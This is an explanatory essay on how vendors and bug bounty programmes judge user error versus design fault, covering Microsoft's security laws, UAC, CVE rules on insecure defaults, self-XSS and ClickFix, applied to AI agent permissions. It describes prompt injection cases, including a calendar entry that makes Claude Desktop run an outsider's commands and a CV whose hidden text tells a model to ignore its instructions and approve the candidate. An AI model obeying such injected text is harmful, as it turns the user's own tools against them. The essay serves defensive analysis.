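# User error or design fault: how security teams assigned blame for self-XSS, phishing, macros and unsafe settings, and what follows for AI agent permissions

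## How a security failure comes to be called the user's fault

In February 2026 the browser-security company LayerX reported that a single Google Calendar entry could make Claude Desktop, Anthropic's AI assistant for personal computers, carry out an outsider's commands. LayerX rated the flaw 10.0, the highest score on the usual severity scale. Anthropic declined to fix it, and a spokesperson said in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* that a victim must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts".

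People have often lost money or data after pasting a stranger's command, typing a password into a fake page, letting a document run a program stored inside it, or leaving a database open to the internet. The company behind the product typically answers that the product worked as it should and the person made a mistake. In several of the best-known cases, the company later changed the product anyway. The reasons for first rejecting the complaint and the reasons for later changing the design both matter when judging a case like Anthropic's.

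### From finder to fix, or to a closed ticket

Most of these verdicts come out of a routine process, which CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. CVD, or coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is the practice of getting a weakness fixed while giving attackers as little advantage as possible. A finder discovers the weakness, and a reporter, often the same person, reports it to the vendor, who makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks the report's accuracy and ranks it against the others waiting. If the report passes this review, engineers prepare a patch, the vendor and finder tell the public, and the organisations that run the product install the patch. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in when the two sides disagree or the vendor stops answering.

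Security teams check and rank reports in a step called triage, where a reported problem can be classed as the user's mistake. Many reports arrive through bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. HackerOne hosts such programmes for other companies. Its *Report States* lists five ways a report can be closed, most of which raise or lower the finder's reputation score.

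| Ending | What it means | Finder's score |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The company fixed the flaw | +7 |
| Informative | The facts are valid but call for no action; often a sign that the company accepts the risk | 0 |
| Duplicate | The company already knew | Depends on the earlier report |
| Not applicable | No valid, reproducible issue | −5 |
| Spam | No legitimate vulnerability, or abuse | −10 |

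None of the five statuses for closing a report is "user error", so a team that blames the user has to choose another, usually "informative" or "not applicable". "Informative" means the team accepts that the finder described something real, whereas "not applicable" means it doesn't, and the finder loses five reputation points. GitLab, a company that hosts software code, gives its staff a blunter option. Its *HackerOne Process* instructs them to decide whether a report is out of scope, informative, a duplicate or "a feature".

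According to Google's *Frequently asked questions* for bug hunters, "Won't fix" can mean that the product is working as intended, that the impact is so small that Google accepts the risk, or that Google's own staff had already found the problem. So a ticket closed with that label is weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Google's accompanying explanation is better evidence, and Google invites finders who think it mistaken to say so on the same ticket.

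The process favours closing reports, because vendors judge their own products and receive many reports. HackerOne's staff may make a first check, but the customer's team makes the final decision on the outcome and severity. Google receives around 200 reports a week, and elsewhere it estimates that about 90% of reports have little or no practical significance for security. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) covers 9,942 publicly disclosed bug bounty reports, of which reviewers had judged only 1,400, roughly one in seven, invalid. The two figures measure different things, but part of the gap probably arises because rejected reports are less likely to be made public. Anyone searching public archives for precedents will therefore tend to find reports that were accepted.

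The load has grown since. Casey Ellis, who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, argues in *Needle problem?* (2026) that AI has made reports almost effortless to send, and that good and bad reports have both multiplied by ten. GitHub, another host of software code, announced stricter rules in *Raising the bar*, which mentions programmes that have shut down altogether. A triager with a long queue needs categories that are quick to apply, and "the victim has to do something first" is among the quickest. This doesn't make the category wrong, but a refusal based on it may reflect a few minutes' sorting rather than a considered view of how people use the product.

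### Defaults, agents, connectors and prompt injection

A default is the setting a product has before anyone changes it. Defaults complicate blame because a person who never opens the settings page still ends up with settings that somebody at the company picked. For example, Anthropic's *Manage Claude's tool access* describes three ways users can choose to load add-ons into a conversation. The default, "Auto", lets Claude decide which add-ons the work needs.

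An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, so it can send an email where a chatbot would only draft one. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes such a system as at least one generative model plus software that lets it take a range of discretionary actions, sometimes with little or no human oversight.

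The tools often come as connectors, add-ons that each give the agent access to one service or data source, such as a mailbox, a calendar or the command line. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched so that developers would not have to build a new link for every pairing of model and data source (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). According to Anthropic's help pages for organisations, an administrator can set the permission for each connector action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", so that Claude might search and summarise email but never send any. The calendar dispute was about two connectors used together, one that could read events and one that could run programs.

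Prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, joined the two. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so. The candidate did this without access to the recruiter's system, by writing something the system would later read.

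David C's explanation of why this is hard to cure bears directly on blame. SQL injection, the older attack in the title, works by putting database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can stop it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats what is in the field as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate the recruiter's request from the candidate's CV. It receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training can make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully prevent it, and recommends limiting what a model can do when an attack succeeds.

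Victims of pasted code or phishing links personally take the step that does the damage, whereas in prompt injection the agent takes it. The user's part came earlier, perhaps by weeks, when they installed a connector or ticked "Always allow". In its reply to LayerX, Anthropic treated that consent as settling who was at fault, and much of the disagreement over agents is about how much responsibility such consent places on the user.

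### Microsoft's ten laws

The classic statement of the vendor's side is Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, a short essay Scott Culp wrote in 2000. It drew on the work of the Microsoft Security Response Center, which receives reports about the company's products. Culp began by sorting the thousands of reports that arrived each year. Some described real flaws, which Microsoft patched. Others "simply result from a mistake someone made in using the product". Many fell in between, describing a real danger that no flaw in the product had caused.

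People tend to remember the essay for the second group, though the ten laws concern the third. Culp told readers not to wait for a patch, because the problems came from the way computers work and neither Microsoft nor any other software company could supply one. Under Law 1, the best known, a machine is "not your computer anymore" once an attacker talks you into running his program. A program can do whatever its user can do, so choosing to run it hands over control. Culp compared this to accepting a sandwich from a stranger, and closed the list by urging readers to exercise sound judgment.

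Culp's argument is about what a company can do more than about who behaved badly. That makes it stronger than a complaint about careless users, but it also makes it depend on the technology of the day. The argument held in 2000. Jesper Johansson, a security specialist who reviewed the essay eight years later in *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*, points out that on Windows 98 and Windows Me any program a user started had full control of the machine.

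Johansson admired the essay but reported that some readers saw it as a way for Microsoft to avoid fixing serious problems. Law 3, which says that an attacker with unrestricted physical access to a computer owns it, drew the most scorn, and Johansson confirmed that Microsoft had used it in several cases to dismiss vulnerability reports. One report concerned a start-up disk that let anyone sitting at a Windows machine set a new administrator password within a minute or two. Later, full-disk encryption became practical, and a thief who had the machine could no longer count on reading its contents. Johansson's verdict on whether Law 3 still held was "a firm probably". The dismissals may have been fair when Microsoft made them, but a design change later fixed much of what it had declared unfixable.

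Johansson also explains "security boundary", a term vendors rely on when they refuse a report. It means a separation that the vendor promises to patch whenever someone gets through, not one that is guaranteed to hold. These boundaries stop programs from breaking out on their own, "without user action". Johansson argues that once an attacker has persuaded the user to act, the weakness lies in people and the vendor's promise no longer applies.

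Microsoft has kept the laws but changed the guidance around them. In 2011 it announced an update in *June Advance Notification Service and 10 Immutable Laws Revisited* and called the laws central to much of its thinking on security. Under the revised Law 1, in Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security*, the computer is no longer "solely" yours. Microsoft has also added a second list, about managing risk, which includes the law that productivity always wins. If security is not easy, people work around it to get their jobs done. Microsoft once asked users for sound judgment, but it now advises security architects to assume that people will fail and to build systems that a single click on a phishing email cannot bring down. This advice is for organisations designing their own defences, and Microsoft promises no patches in it.

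GitHub still applies the older reasoning in *Raising the bar*. Discussing reports in which a user copies a malicious project or asks an AI tool to analyse untrusted code, it concludes that "the security boundary is the user's decision to trust that content". It lists prompt injection through content the user chose to supply as one such case. This is an odd boundary by Johansson's definition, because a vendor can't patch a user's decision as it can patch software. GitHub has in effect stated where its own commitment ends, which is useful for finders to know, but this leaves open whether people are able to make the decision well.

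### Three questions inside "whose fault?"

Disputes like these are hard to settle partly because "whose fault was it?" combines three questions. The first is whether the problem is a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that the maker is expected to fix. People disagree about what the written definitions cover. The second is whether anyone should change the design, however the problem is classified. The third is who pays for the loss.

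Culp's Law 7 concerns encryption, and he illustrated it with a householder who fits the strongest lock in the world and leaves the key under the doormat. Suppose a builder hands over a block of flats with a spare key under every mat, and a line in the welcome pack advises owners to move it. One owner forgets, and a burglar uses the key to get in. The lock is not defective, because it opened with its own key. The builder should still stop leaving keys under mats, because keeping them at the office is easy and in any large block somebody will forget. Neither of those answers settles who bears the loss of a stolen television, which depends on the owner's insurance, the sale contract and the local law. The owner should have moved the key, but that does not settle whether the builder should change its practice or who bears the loss.

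In practice, security teams already separate whether a report counts as a vulnerability from whether the design should change, though they don't always make this distinction clear to finders. Some reports that GitHub receives show no significant security impact but still lead it to change code or documentation, and for those it now sends branded merchandise instead of money. When a company closes a HackerOne report as "informative" because it accepts the risk, it acknowledges that the risk exists but leaves the product unchanged. Neither scheme covers compensation for the victim's loss. Triage decides what the finder receives, in money or points, so a closed ticket is not a ruling on whether the victim should be compensated.

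Someone judging a particular case can keep the three apart by asking six narrower questions. Does the written definition of a vulnerability cover what happened? Could the user see what the step would do before taking it? (People who paste unfamiliar code into a browser mostly cannot.) If the danger was visible, would ordinary care have been enough, day after day, against someone trying to deceive the user? Would a safer default have prevented the harm without burdening users more than they would accept? Who chose the unsafe setting: the user, an administrator, or the company that shipped it that way? Who bears the loss, by law or by contract? The first question is about classification, the next four are mainly about design, and the last is about money. The sequence is an original arrangement, not an official standard. Its one firm recommendation is to leave the question of loss until the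 end, because an early view about who should pay tends to influence the other answers.

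## Check the report against the written definition of a vulnerability

Suppose a firm installs a program whose administrator password is "admin", nobody changes it, and an intruder logs in. The program probably has no vulnerability under the definition Microsoft presented in 2005, because the trouble was a weak password. It probably does have one under the current rules of CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number other organisations can track. Anyone assigning blame should therefore find out which definition applies, and what it leaves out, before looking closely at anybody's conduct.

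### Proper use, misconfiguration and intention

Microsoft's older definition comes from *What IS a security vulnerability, anyway?*, an article by Scott Culp, who also wrote the ten laws. Culp defined a vulnerability as a flaw that makes it infeasible, "even when using the product properly", to stop an attacker from gaining privileges, controlling the system, compromising its data or assuming trust that nobody granted.

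Under the clause about proper use, the maker can't dismiss a finder's report by saying the user should have been careful if a careful user could not have avoided the harm. But if some proper way of using the product avoids the harm, the product has no vulnerability, even if hardly anyone uses it that way. The maker also has a large say in what counts as proper, since it writes the manual.

Kang (2005), an adviser at Microsoft, kept the clause in the conference slides *Inside the Microsoft Security Response Process*, but relaxed the definition to include flaws that made defence "infeasible or difficult". The same slide listed weak passwords, misconfigured systems and ciphers that were weak by design as things that are not vulnerabilities. It did not distinguish between systems that their owners had misconfigured and systems that arrived that way. Among the triage questions, "Could it be a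 result of misconfiguration?" came under the definition. Whether the affected component was on by default came under impact, which concerned how serious a flaw was once somebody had accepted it as a vulnerability.

Microsoft later dropped the clause about proper use. Its *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* defines a vulnerability as any weakness in a product that could let an attacker compromise the product's integrity, availability or confidentiality. On its own, that sentence would cover the "admin" password, but the explanation beneath it limits "weakness" to inadvertent ones, so a weakness that the designers chose is not a vulnerability.

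Microsoft uses encryption as an example. Choosing a 40-bit cipher for a product would not be a vulnerability, even though the protection would be too weak for some purposes, because the weakness is deliberate. A programming mistake that made a 256-bit cipher discard half its key would be a vulnerability, even though the damaged cipher would still have 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the damaged cipher would have 2<sup>88</sup> times as many possible keys as the 40-bit one.

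Limiting the definition to accidents has a practical reason. The Microsoft Security Response Center issues patches, which are good for restoring what developers intended. Changing what they intended takes a redesign, and customers may rely on the old behaviour. But developers choose nearly all defaults, so this definition excludes most complaints about them. "Working as intended" is then a correct reason not to classify such a complaint as a vulnerability, but it doesn't settle whether the default was a good choice.

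Microsoft called its definition of a vulnerability informal, a tool for setting priorities, and "the first word" on a report. Staff sometimes issued security bulletins for problems that did not meet it, and could pass over a flaw that did if the conditions for an attack were rare enough. When an investigation found a bug that was not a vulnerability, the product team could still fix it in a later release.

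### The Windows servicing criteria

Microsoft has published more detailed criteria for Windows since 2018. For each report, staff ask whether the flaw defeats the purpose of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance where that is commercially reasonable. Otherwise, the problem normally waits to be considered for a future version of Windows.

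Most disputes are about the meaning of the word "boundary". Microsoft defines it as a logical separation between the code and data of areas with different levels of trust. It names ten for Windows and promises to defend them all, including those between one user and another, between a website and the rest of the machine, and between two virtual machines.

In a separate table, Microsoft lists three things that people commonly mistake for boundaries. One is the step from administrator to kernel, the core of the operating system. An administrator can already switch off security features and uninstall updates, so a program that moves from administrator rights into the kernel gains little. The other two are a type of lightweight container whose contents share one kernel, and a group of accounts that manage virtual machines. Microsoft says the table is incomplete and that a component counts as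 a boundary only if Microsoft has explicitly named it as one.

Microsoft lists User Account Control, the Windows consent prompt, only in a third table, for "defense-in-depth" features, which add protection but have limitations built into their design. Its entries under servicing and bounty are both "No", so a bypass qualifies for neither a patch nor a bounty, even though the first of the two questions mentions security features.

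Microsoft reasons that bypassing such a feature poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must also have a vulnerability that affects a boundary or use another technique "such as social engineering", which means getting a person to take the step the attacker needs. This reasoning is sound if people are hard to deceive, but if deceiving them is easy, the feature may be the only thing keeping an attacker from compromising a deceived user's machine, and "no direct risk" understates the harm a bypass can do.

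### User Account Control and Administrator Protection

User Account Control, introduced with Windows Vista, lets people who administer their own computers run most programs with limited rights and shows a prompt when a program needs more. A standard user must then enter an administrator's password, but an administrator only has to click. Microsoft's definition gives this click as its example of something that is not a boundary, so a weakness that lets a program skip it is not a vulnerability.

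Google Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, traced the history of User Account Control in January 2026. The limited user and the administrator were the same account with different privileges, so the two sides shared files and settings. Once it became clear that the separation would not hold, Microsoft downgraded User Account Control from a security boundary to a feature. In Windows 7, it reduced prompts by letting selected Microsoft programs gain administrator rights without one. Users could choose to see a prompt every time, but few changed the default.

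Because of the reclassification, Microsoft stopped prioritizing fixes for bypasses, and a public collection now lists 81 techniques. Microsoft has closed some of them in major updates without officially acknowledging the fixes, but others still work on current versions of Windows 11, and malware regularly uses known ones. Project Zero's researcher noticed a possible bypass years ago but set it aside because there was "no point reporting it".

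In Microsoft's defence, the design could not support a stronger promise. If the company had called the consent prompt a security boundary, it would have had to keep patching a separation that leaked by design. The classification was honest towards researchers, who read the servicing criteria. It did little for users, who don't read them and can't tell from the prompt that Microsoft regards it as a convenience with some protective value.

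Microsoft eventually changed the design. Administrator Protection, a Windows 11 feature, creates a hidden, separate administrator account and uses it only for the task in hand. The user must authorise each such task, and no program is exempt. Microsoft calls this a new security boundary "with support to fix any reported security bugs". It invited the Project Zero researcher to look for problems before release and promised to fix any that turned up. The researcher found nine ways to bypass the feature, and Microsoft fixed them all.

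Some of the nine were old weaknesses of User Account Control for which test cases were already public. In a February 2026 follow-up, Google Project Zero concluded that more rigorous testing during development would have caught many of these, and suggested that one had slipped through because it had been "just a UAC bypass". That looks like a hidden drawback of the earlier verdict. When a company tells finders that a kind of problem doesn't count as a vulnerability, some stop reporting it, and the company may lose track of the cases it already knows about. It needs that knowledge when it decides to build something stronger.

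A bypass of Administrator Protection can now receive a CVE number. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records a flaw that let an authorised attacker bypass the feature, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. Under its criteria for the old prompt, Microsoft would by default have left such a report for a future version. The treatment differs because Microsoft changed the design and, with it, what it was willing to promise.

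Few people are likely to benefit yet. Microsoft released the feature in an optional update in October 2025 and disabled it by 1 December because of a compatibility problem with applications. It has since returned but is off by default, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (29 September 2026). Administrators can enable it through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, or through Group Policy, but Microsoft advises against this on machines that need certain virtualisation features. Whether a program that silently gains administrator rights has exploited a vulnerability or only bypassed a feature may therefore depend on a setting that most owners have never seen.

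The stronger boundary also doesn't cover what the user approves. The Project Zero researcher took a bypass to mean getting administrator rights without a prompt. A program that shows the prompt and gets consent hasn't bypassed the boundary, although the researcher points out that the prompt doesn't necessarily show what the program is about to do. The researcher left open whether the feature will hold up even as this narrower kind of boundary.

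### Insecure defaults under the CVE rules

A finder can check a report against the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, which the product's maker did not write. The definition requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it extends to conditions that allow a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". It doesn't require that the product was used properly, and a deliberate design choice can qualify. Because the policy can be implicit, a default setting can count as a vulnerability even if the maker promised nothing in writing.

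The maker still often decides first, since many makers are CNAs for their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA best placed to handle a flaw gets the first opportunity to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond for 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide for itself. If the flaw is not public and the CNA decides it is not a vulnerability, the finder has to start a dispute to get a second opinion.

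The CVE Program's rules use "MUST" for requirements, "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MAY" for options. Until this summer, the rule on defaults was a single sentence in the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), version 4.1, unchanged from version 4.0: CNAs SHOULD treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities.

Part of the debate over that sentence took place on GitHub, where zmanion collected the objections in *Vulnerability determination for insecure default configurations*. One was that "insecure" is subjective and its meaning varies with time, opinion and context, so a CNA can't easily apply it. Makers might also choose worse designs to stay out of the catalogue, or feel that CVE numbers "nitpick" basic choices they had made mainly to get a product working. On the other side, the catalogue already held many entries for insecure defaults, and any wording would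 leave CVE with some subjectivity.

Discussions in a CVE working group kept returning to an "element of surprise". A risky default would tend to count as a vulnerability if it surprised people, but not if it was well known, clearly documented and consistent over time. zmanion proposed leaving the existing sentence alone, deleting it, or rewriting it around surprise, and drafted a version of the rewrite. Under an optional extension, CNAs SHOULD NOT class consistently well-documented and widely known open defaults as vulnerabilities.

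Version 4.2.0, in force since 25 August 2026, uses the idea of surprise but is stricter with makers than that draft. It keeps the recommendation that insecure defaults are vulnerabilities and adds that CNAs MUST make a reasonable effort to understand the default settings in question, and SHOULD consider documentation, general knowledge and common uses of the product.

| Rule | The setting | What the CNA does |
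|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3.2 | A default whose security behaviour is surprising, unexpected or poorly documented | SHOULD call it a vulnerability |
| 4.1.3.3 | A default that enables direct exploitation | SHOULD call it a vulnerability |
| 4.1.3.4 | A default that is consistently well documented and widely known | MAY decide it is not one |
| 4.1.3.5 | A change from the default by an authorised user, if well documented or commonly understood | SHOULD NOT call it a vulnerability |
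| 4.1.3.6 | A default that the maker calls a vulnerability, or changes in order to address one | SHOULD agree with the maker |

The draft's "SHOULD NOT" for familiar defaults is now a "MAY", so a maker can cite its documentation to argue its case, but that doesn't guarantee the outcome. If a CNA has tried in good faith and still can't decide whether something is a vulnerability, it SHOULD assign a CVE number. The CVE Program reasons that people can then at least identify and discuss the issue.

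The rule about a maker that changes its own default covers only changes made "to address a Vulnerability", so it helps finders mainly when the maker is open about its reason. In an example from before the new rules, Misskey, an open-source social network, had an insecure initial value for a setting meant to stop attackers from evading limits on login attempts, and its developers fixed the flaw by reversing that value. CIRCL's *CWE-1188*, a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists the flaw among entries for insecure defaults. A company that makes the same change but calls it an improvement has not conceded that the old default was a vulnerability, and a judge who cites the change as proof that it was goes further than the rule does.

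### When attitudes change

Under the CVE Program's rule 4.1.13, changes in society and technology MAY create new vulnerabilities in products that have not changed. One of the program's examples is increased computing power, which has made old cryptographic methods insecure. Another is a change in attitudes towards protocols that send data as plain text. A 2020 entry, CVE-2020-29380, is based on that change.

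Microsoft gives the opposite answer in an almost identical case. Its definition excludes problems that come from following an imperfect but widely accepted standard, and its example is a browser that connects to a file server in plain text because the file-transfer standard requires it. Neither organisation is mistaken, because Microsoft asks whether its programmers did what the standard required, while the CVE Program lets a CNA ask whether people still accept the result.

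An old refusal may therefore be worth reconsidering. "This was normal when we shipped it" explains the maker's choice but doesn't settle how a CNA should class the product now. The rule permits CNAs to reconsider but doesn't require it, and revisions to the rules don't apply retroactively to existing entries. A CNA also needs some evidence that attitudes have changed, such as a shift in industry practice, because a finder's impatience with an old design is a weak basis for assigning a CVE number.

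### One open setting, three verdicts

A made-up product shows how the rules classify cases differently even when they look alike to the victim. A company sells a program that displays a firm's sales figures on an internal web page. Anyone who can reach the program's administration page can download every customer record.

In the first version, the administration page needs no password, and the manual doesn't mention this. A customer connects the program to the internet so that staff can work from home, and an outsider finds the page. The impact is clear because the outsider has gained access to data. Rule 4.1.3.2 applies because the behaviour is undocumented and surprising. Rule 4.1.3.3 also applies because the outsider needs only the address. The CNA should call this a vulnerability, and "the customer put it on the internet" is a poor reply if people commonly use the program to work from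 home.

Now suppose that for ten years the manual has opened with a warning about the missing password, and that people who install such programs generally know about it, so it no longer surprises them. Direct exploitation is still possible, so rule 4.1.3.3 still points towards a vulnerability, but rule 4.1.3.4 allows the CNA to decide otherwise, and either decision is defensible. A careful CNA would want to know whether the people who install this program, perhaps office managers rather than engineers, share that knowledge. If it still can't decide, the recommendation is to err on the side of assignment, which favours the finder.

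In the last version, the program ships with a password on the administration page. The customer's administrator turns the password off so that a contractor can get in, then forgets to turn it back on. The manual describes what this setting does. Rule 4.1.3.5 applies here, and the CNA should not call the result a vulnerability. The answer could change if the setting did something other than what the manual described, for example if a setting labelled "allow office network" opened the page to everyone. The general definition would then apply again, because the product would have done something the administrator had not authorised.

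The customer list is stolen in all of these cases, but the classification depends on who put the setting there and how much anyone could have known about it. The classification also doesn't settle whether the design was at fault in the last case, where the company could have made the switch turn off automatically after a day.

### Does documentation show that users understood?

The CVE rules rely heavily on documentation, for good reasons. A CNA can read a manual but can't interview everyone who installed the product. Relying on documentation is also fair to makers, who need some way to offer risky settings to people who have a use for them. And many of the products are for professionals, whose job includes reading the instructions.

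A manual is weak evidence of understanding, though. It shows that the maker disclosed something, but not that anyone read it, connected it with their own situation or remembered it when it mattered. The maker also controls the manual. If a warning were enough to keep a default out of the catalogue, writing one would usually take less work than changing the default, and the rules would reward makers for choosing the warning.

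Earlier practice suggests that a warning in the documentation has not always kept an unsafe default from being treated as a vulnerability. A CVE entry published in 2022 covered Apache CouchDB, a database whose default installation let an outsider gain administrator access without logging in. According to the entry, as CIRCL reproduces it, the documentation had "always made recommendations" for securing an installation, including the use of a firewall. This is only one entry, and another project might have relied on its manual and refused to call the default a vulnerability.

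The standard category for such flaws supports the same conclusion. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of kinds of weakness, describes an insecure default as one that the installer, administrator or maintainer is supposed to change. The description already includes the maker's expectation that customers will change the setting, so citing that expectation, a common defence, can't by itself show that there is no weakness. GCVE's *CWE-1188*, a page from another vulnerability database, counts 502 entries that refer to the category. The page doesn't show how many of those products had good manuals, so the number proves little about documentation.

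Version 4.2.0 partly addresses the difficulty through a small difference in wording. A maker can excuse a default only if it is consistently well documented *and* widely known, but can excuse a user's change if it is well documented *or* commonly understood. Documentation that nobody reads can therefore excuse a user's change but not a default.

The usual justification for the lighter test is that someone who changes a setting has at least visited it and made a choice. That is a reasonable basis for deciding whose weakness it is, but poor evidence that the person understood the consequences, especially when the manual explains each setting separately and the danger comes from combining two of them. Someone who ticks "Always allow" for one of an AI agent's connectors and later installs another may be in that position. The rules don't let a CNA refuse such a report solely because of the type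 of technology, in this case AI, but the CNA may well find that the user made documented changes.

Rule 4.1.3.5 also has no exception for authorised users who change a setting because an attacker persuaded them to. They had the right to make the change, and the manual described it. In self-XSS, victims run an attacker's code in their own browsers. Bug bounty programmes that exclude self-XSS refuse reports on similar grounds, even when the victims had little way of knowing what they were running.

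## Ask what the user could see: self-XSS and pasted commands

Self-XSS takes its name from cross-site scripting, or XSS, a common flaw in websites. If a site that displays readers' comments treats them as part of the page instead of as plain text, an attacker can post a comment containing code, and the browser of everyone who opens the page will run it. The browser handles the attacker's code like the site's own, so the code can read private messages or post in the reader's name, even though the reader only visited the page. A programmer can fix this by making the site handle comments as text, and hardly anyone disputes that such a site has a vulnerability.

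In self-XSS, the site has no flaw that lets an attacker reach other users, so the attacker gets victims to enter the code themselves. They usually paste it into the developer console, a browser panel where programmers type commands that act on the current page. Google tells Chrome users that the bait is typically access to hidden features, a supposed security test, or a way to hack a website for gain. The code runs with the powers of the victim's account, and the attacker can take that account over.

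Some sites have a partial fault, such as a profile field that runs any code its owner enters but shows the result only to them. An attacker must still persuade the owner to enter the code, so bounty programmes usually treat this as self-XSS too.

### Why bug bounty programmes refuse it

HackerOne's *Core Ineligible Findings*, a ready-made list of exclusions for the company's customers, puts "self-exploitation, such as self-XSS" under "theoretical vulnerabilities that require unlikely user interaction or circumstances". Programmes close such reports as invalid except in rare cases. *Product Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reporting*, a policy from the railway equipment maker Wabtec, excludes flaws that depend on victims performing "extremely unlikely actions" and gives self-XSS as the example. An older Google guide for bug hunters, *Bag of tricks*, lists "Do-it-yourself XSS" among the findings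 that don't qualify.

The policies justify the exclusion by claiming that victims are unlikely to cooperate, but a better reason is that the console works the same way on every website. If someone could paste harmful code while logged in to one shop, they could do the same on its competitors' sites, and the shop's engineers would have nothing to fix. The shop would therefore be correct to say that this kind of self-XSS is not a vulnerability in its site.

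The claim about likelihood is weaker, because an action that is unlikely for any one person can still be likely to happen at least once in a large group. If one visitor in a thousand obeys a set of strange instructions, an attacker who gets 50,000 people to look at the page will have about 50 victims. HackerOne's list also forbids testing by social engineering unless a programme explicitly authorises it. The ban protects ordinary people from experiments, but it means that finders can rarely gather evidence to challenge a triager's guess about how people behave.

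HackerOne makes an exception if the flaw "can be used to attack a different account", and Wabtec will consider self-XSS when the site stores the code. These exceptions matter because self-XSS can be combined with another weakness. The profile field alone can harm only someone who types code into it. But if a second weakness let an outsider fill in the field, the owner would only have to open the profile page for the code to run, which is ordinary XSS. The second weakness might also look minor alone, so a triager who closes a report about the field should keep it where colleagues can find it, because the two weaknesses together may deserve a different verdict.

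### How browsers came to block the paste

Browser makers and websites changed their designs while the exclusions stayed in place. *Attack Techniques* (2024), a post on the text/plain blog by a Microsoft product manager who works on Defender security software, traces the changes back to about 2011. Attackers were then persuading people to paste code into the browser's address bar, which would run any text that began with "javascript:". The code got into the victim's Facebook account and spread to friends and contacts. Browsers began to drop that prefix from pasted text, so anyone who wanted to run code there had to type the prefix by hand.

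Attackers could still use the console, and a website can't control what its visitors paste there. It can print a message there, however, and several sites did. Facebook told users that if someone had asked them to paste something there to enable a feature or hack an account, "it is a scam and will give them access to your Facebook account" (Willison, 2019, *What is a Self-XSS scam?*). The warning was in the right place and in language a victim could understand, but it protected only people on that site who stopped to read it.

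Chrome and Firefox then began to block the paste itself. Chrome checks the console history, a list of the commands someone has typed and run there, which it keeps for each browser profile. If the list has at least five entries, Chrome treats the user as experienced and shows no warning. If it has fewer, Chrome blocks the paste and shows a warning, and the user must type "allow pasting" to continue. In Chrome's code editor, the warning is a dialog box that requires the same words. Chrome asks only once per profile.

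Google calls this rule a very simple heuristic. It reasoned that developers usually glance at code before running it and shouldn't be slowed down, while other people are at much higher risk. The rule is crude, since a pupil who ran five commands in a school lesson would count as "experienced". An attacker can also add "now type allow pasting" to the instructions. But the victim then has to type words that describe what is happening while a warning is on the screen, which is more than the console used to require.

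Google therefore built a defence against "Do-it-yourself XSS", even though it wouldn't pay bounties for reports of it. The two decisions are compatible because the bounty rule concerned flaws in Google's websites, whereas the defence changed a browser in which a dangerous step had looked like any other.

### Habituation

People respond less to a warning when they see it often and nothing bad follows, which psychologists call habituation. Habituation differs from carelessness because the person has correctly learned that the warning is nearly always irrelevant. Office's macro warning bar and the approval prompts of AI agents can lose their effect in the same way.

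*Attack Techniques* considers warning people about every paste into a sensitive place, but points out that 99.99% of the time nothing bad is happening. At that rate, which is a rough figure for the sake of argument, one paste in 10,000 would be dangerous. Someone who pasted ten times a day would see about 10,000 warnings, over nearly three years, for each one that mattered. By then they would probably click "yes" without reading the warning.

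When a company points out that a victim dismissed a warning, a judge should ask how many identical warnings that person had already dismissed without harm. Chrome's guard does well here because a developer sees it at most once. It is harder to tell whether the guard works. Google expects the extra step to make people more likely to read the warning, but it gives no success rate in its explanation. It invites websites that have their own warnings to get in touch about measuring the effect.

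Attackers' behaviour provides some indirect evidence. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) describes a newer scam in which victims paste commands into Windows itself. Early versions sent people to Windows Terminal, a program for typing commands, or to PowerShell, a similar tool. Terminal shows a warning when someone pastes several lines at once. Microsoft thinks this may have deterred victims, and that attackers changed their instructions as a result. If so, the warning had only limited success, since the scam carried on elsewhere.

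### ClickFix

A ClickFix attack starts with a page that seems to report a small technical problem. Victims may reach it through an emailed link, an advertisement or a legitimate site that attackers have taken over. In one of the first campaigns, in May 2024, attackers sent tens of thousands of emails to organisations in the United States and Canada. The attachment looked like a Word document that had failed to open, with a button marked "How to fix". Later pages imitated the familiar box that asks visitors to prove they are human.

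When the victim clicks, the page silently copies a command to the clipboard. The page then shows instructions to press the Windows key and R, paste, and press Enter. The first step opens the Run dialog, a small box for running programs and commands. Microsoft believes attackers rely on most people not knowing what the box is for. The command downloads malware, often a program that steals passwords and other data. Automated defences may let the command through because a person ran it.

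The victim sees very little of this. They didn't choose the text on the clipboard, and they may first see it when it appears in the box. It is typically a dense line of code, and attackers sometimes add a phrase such as "I am not a robot" with a made-up verification number. These words fit the victim's belief that they are finishing a security check.

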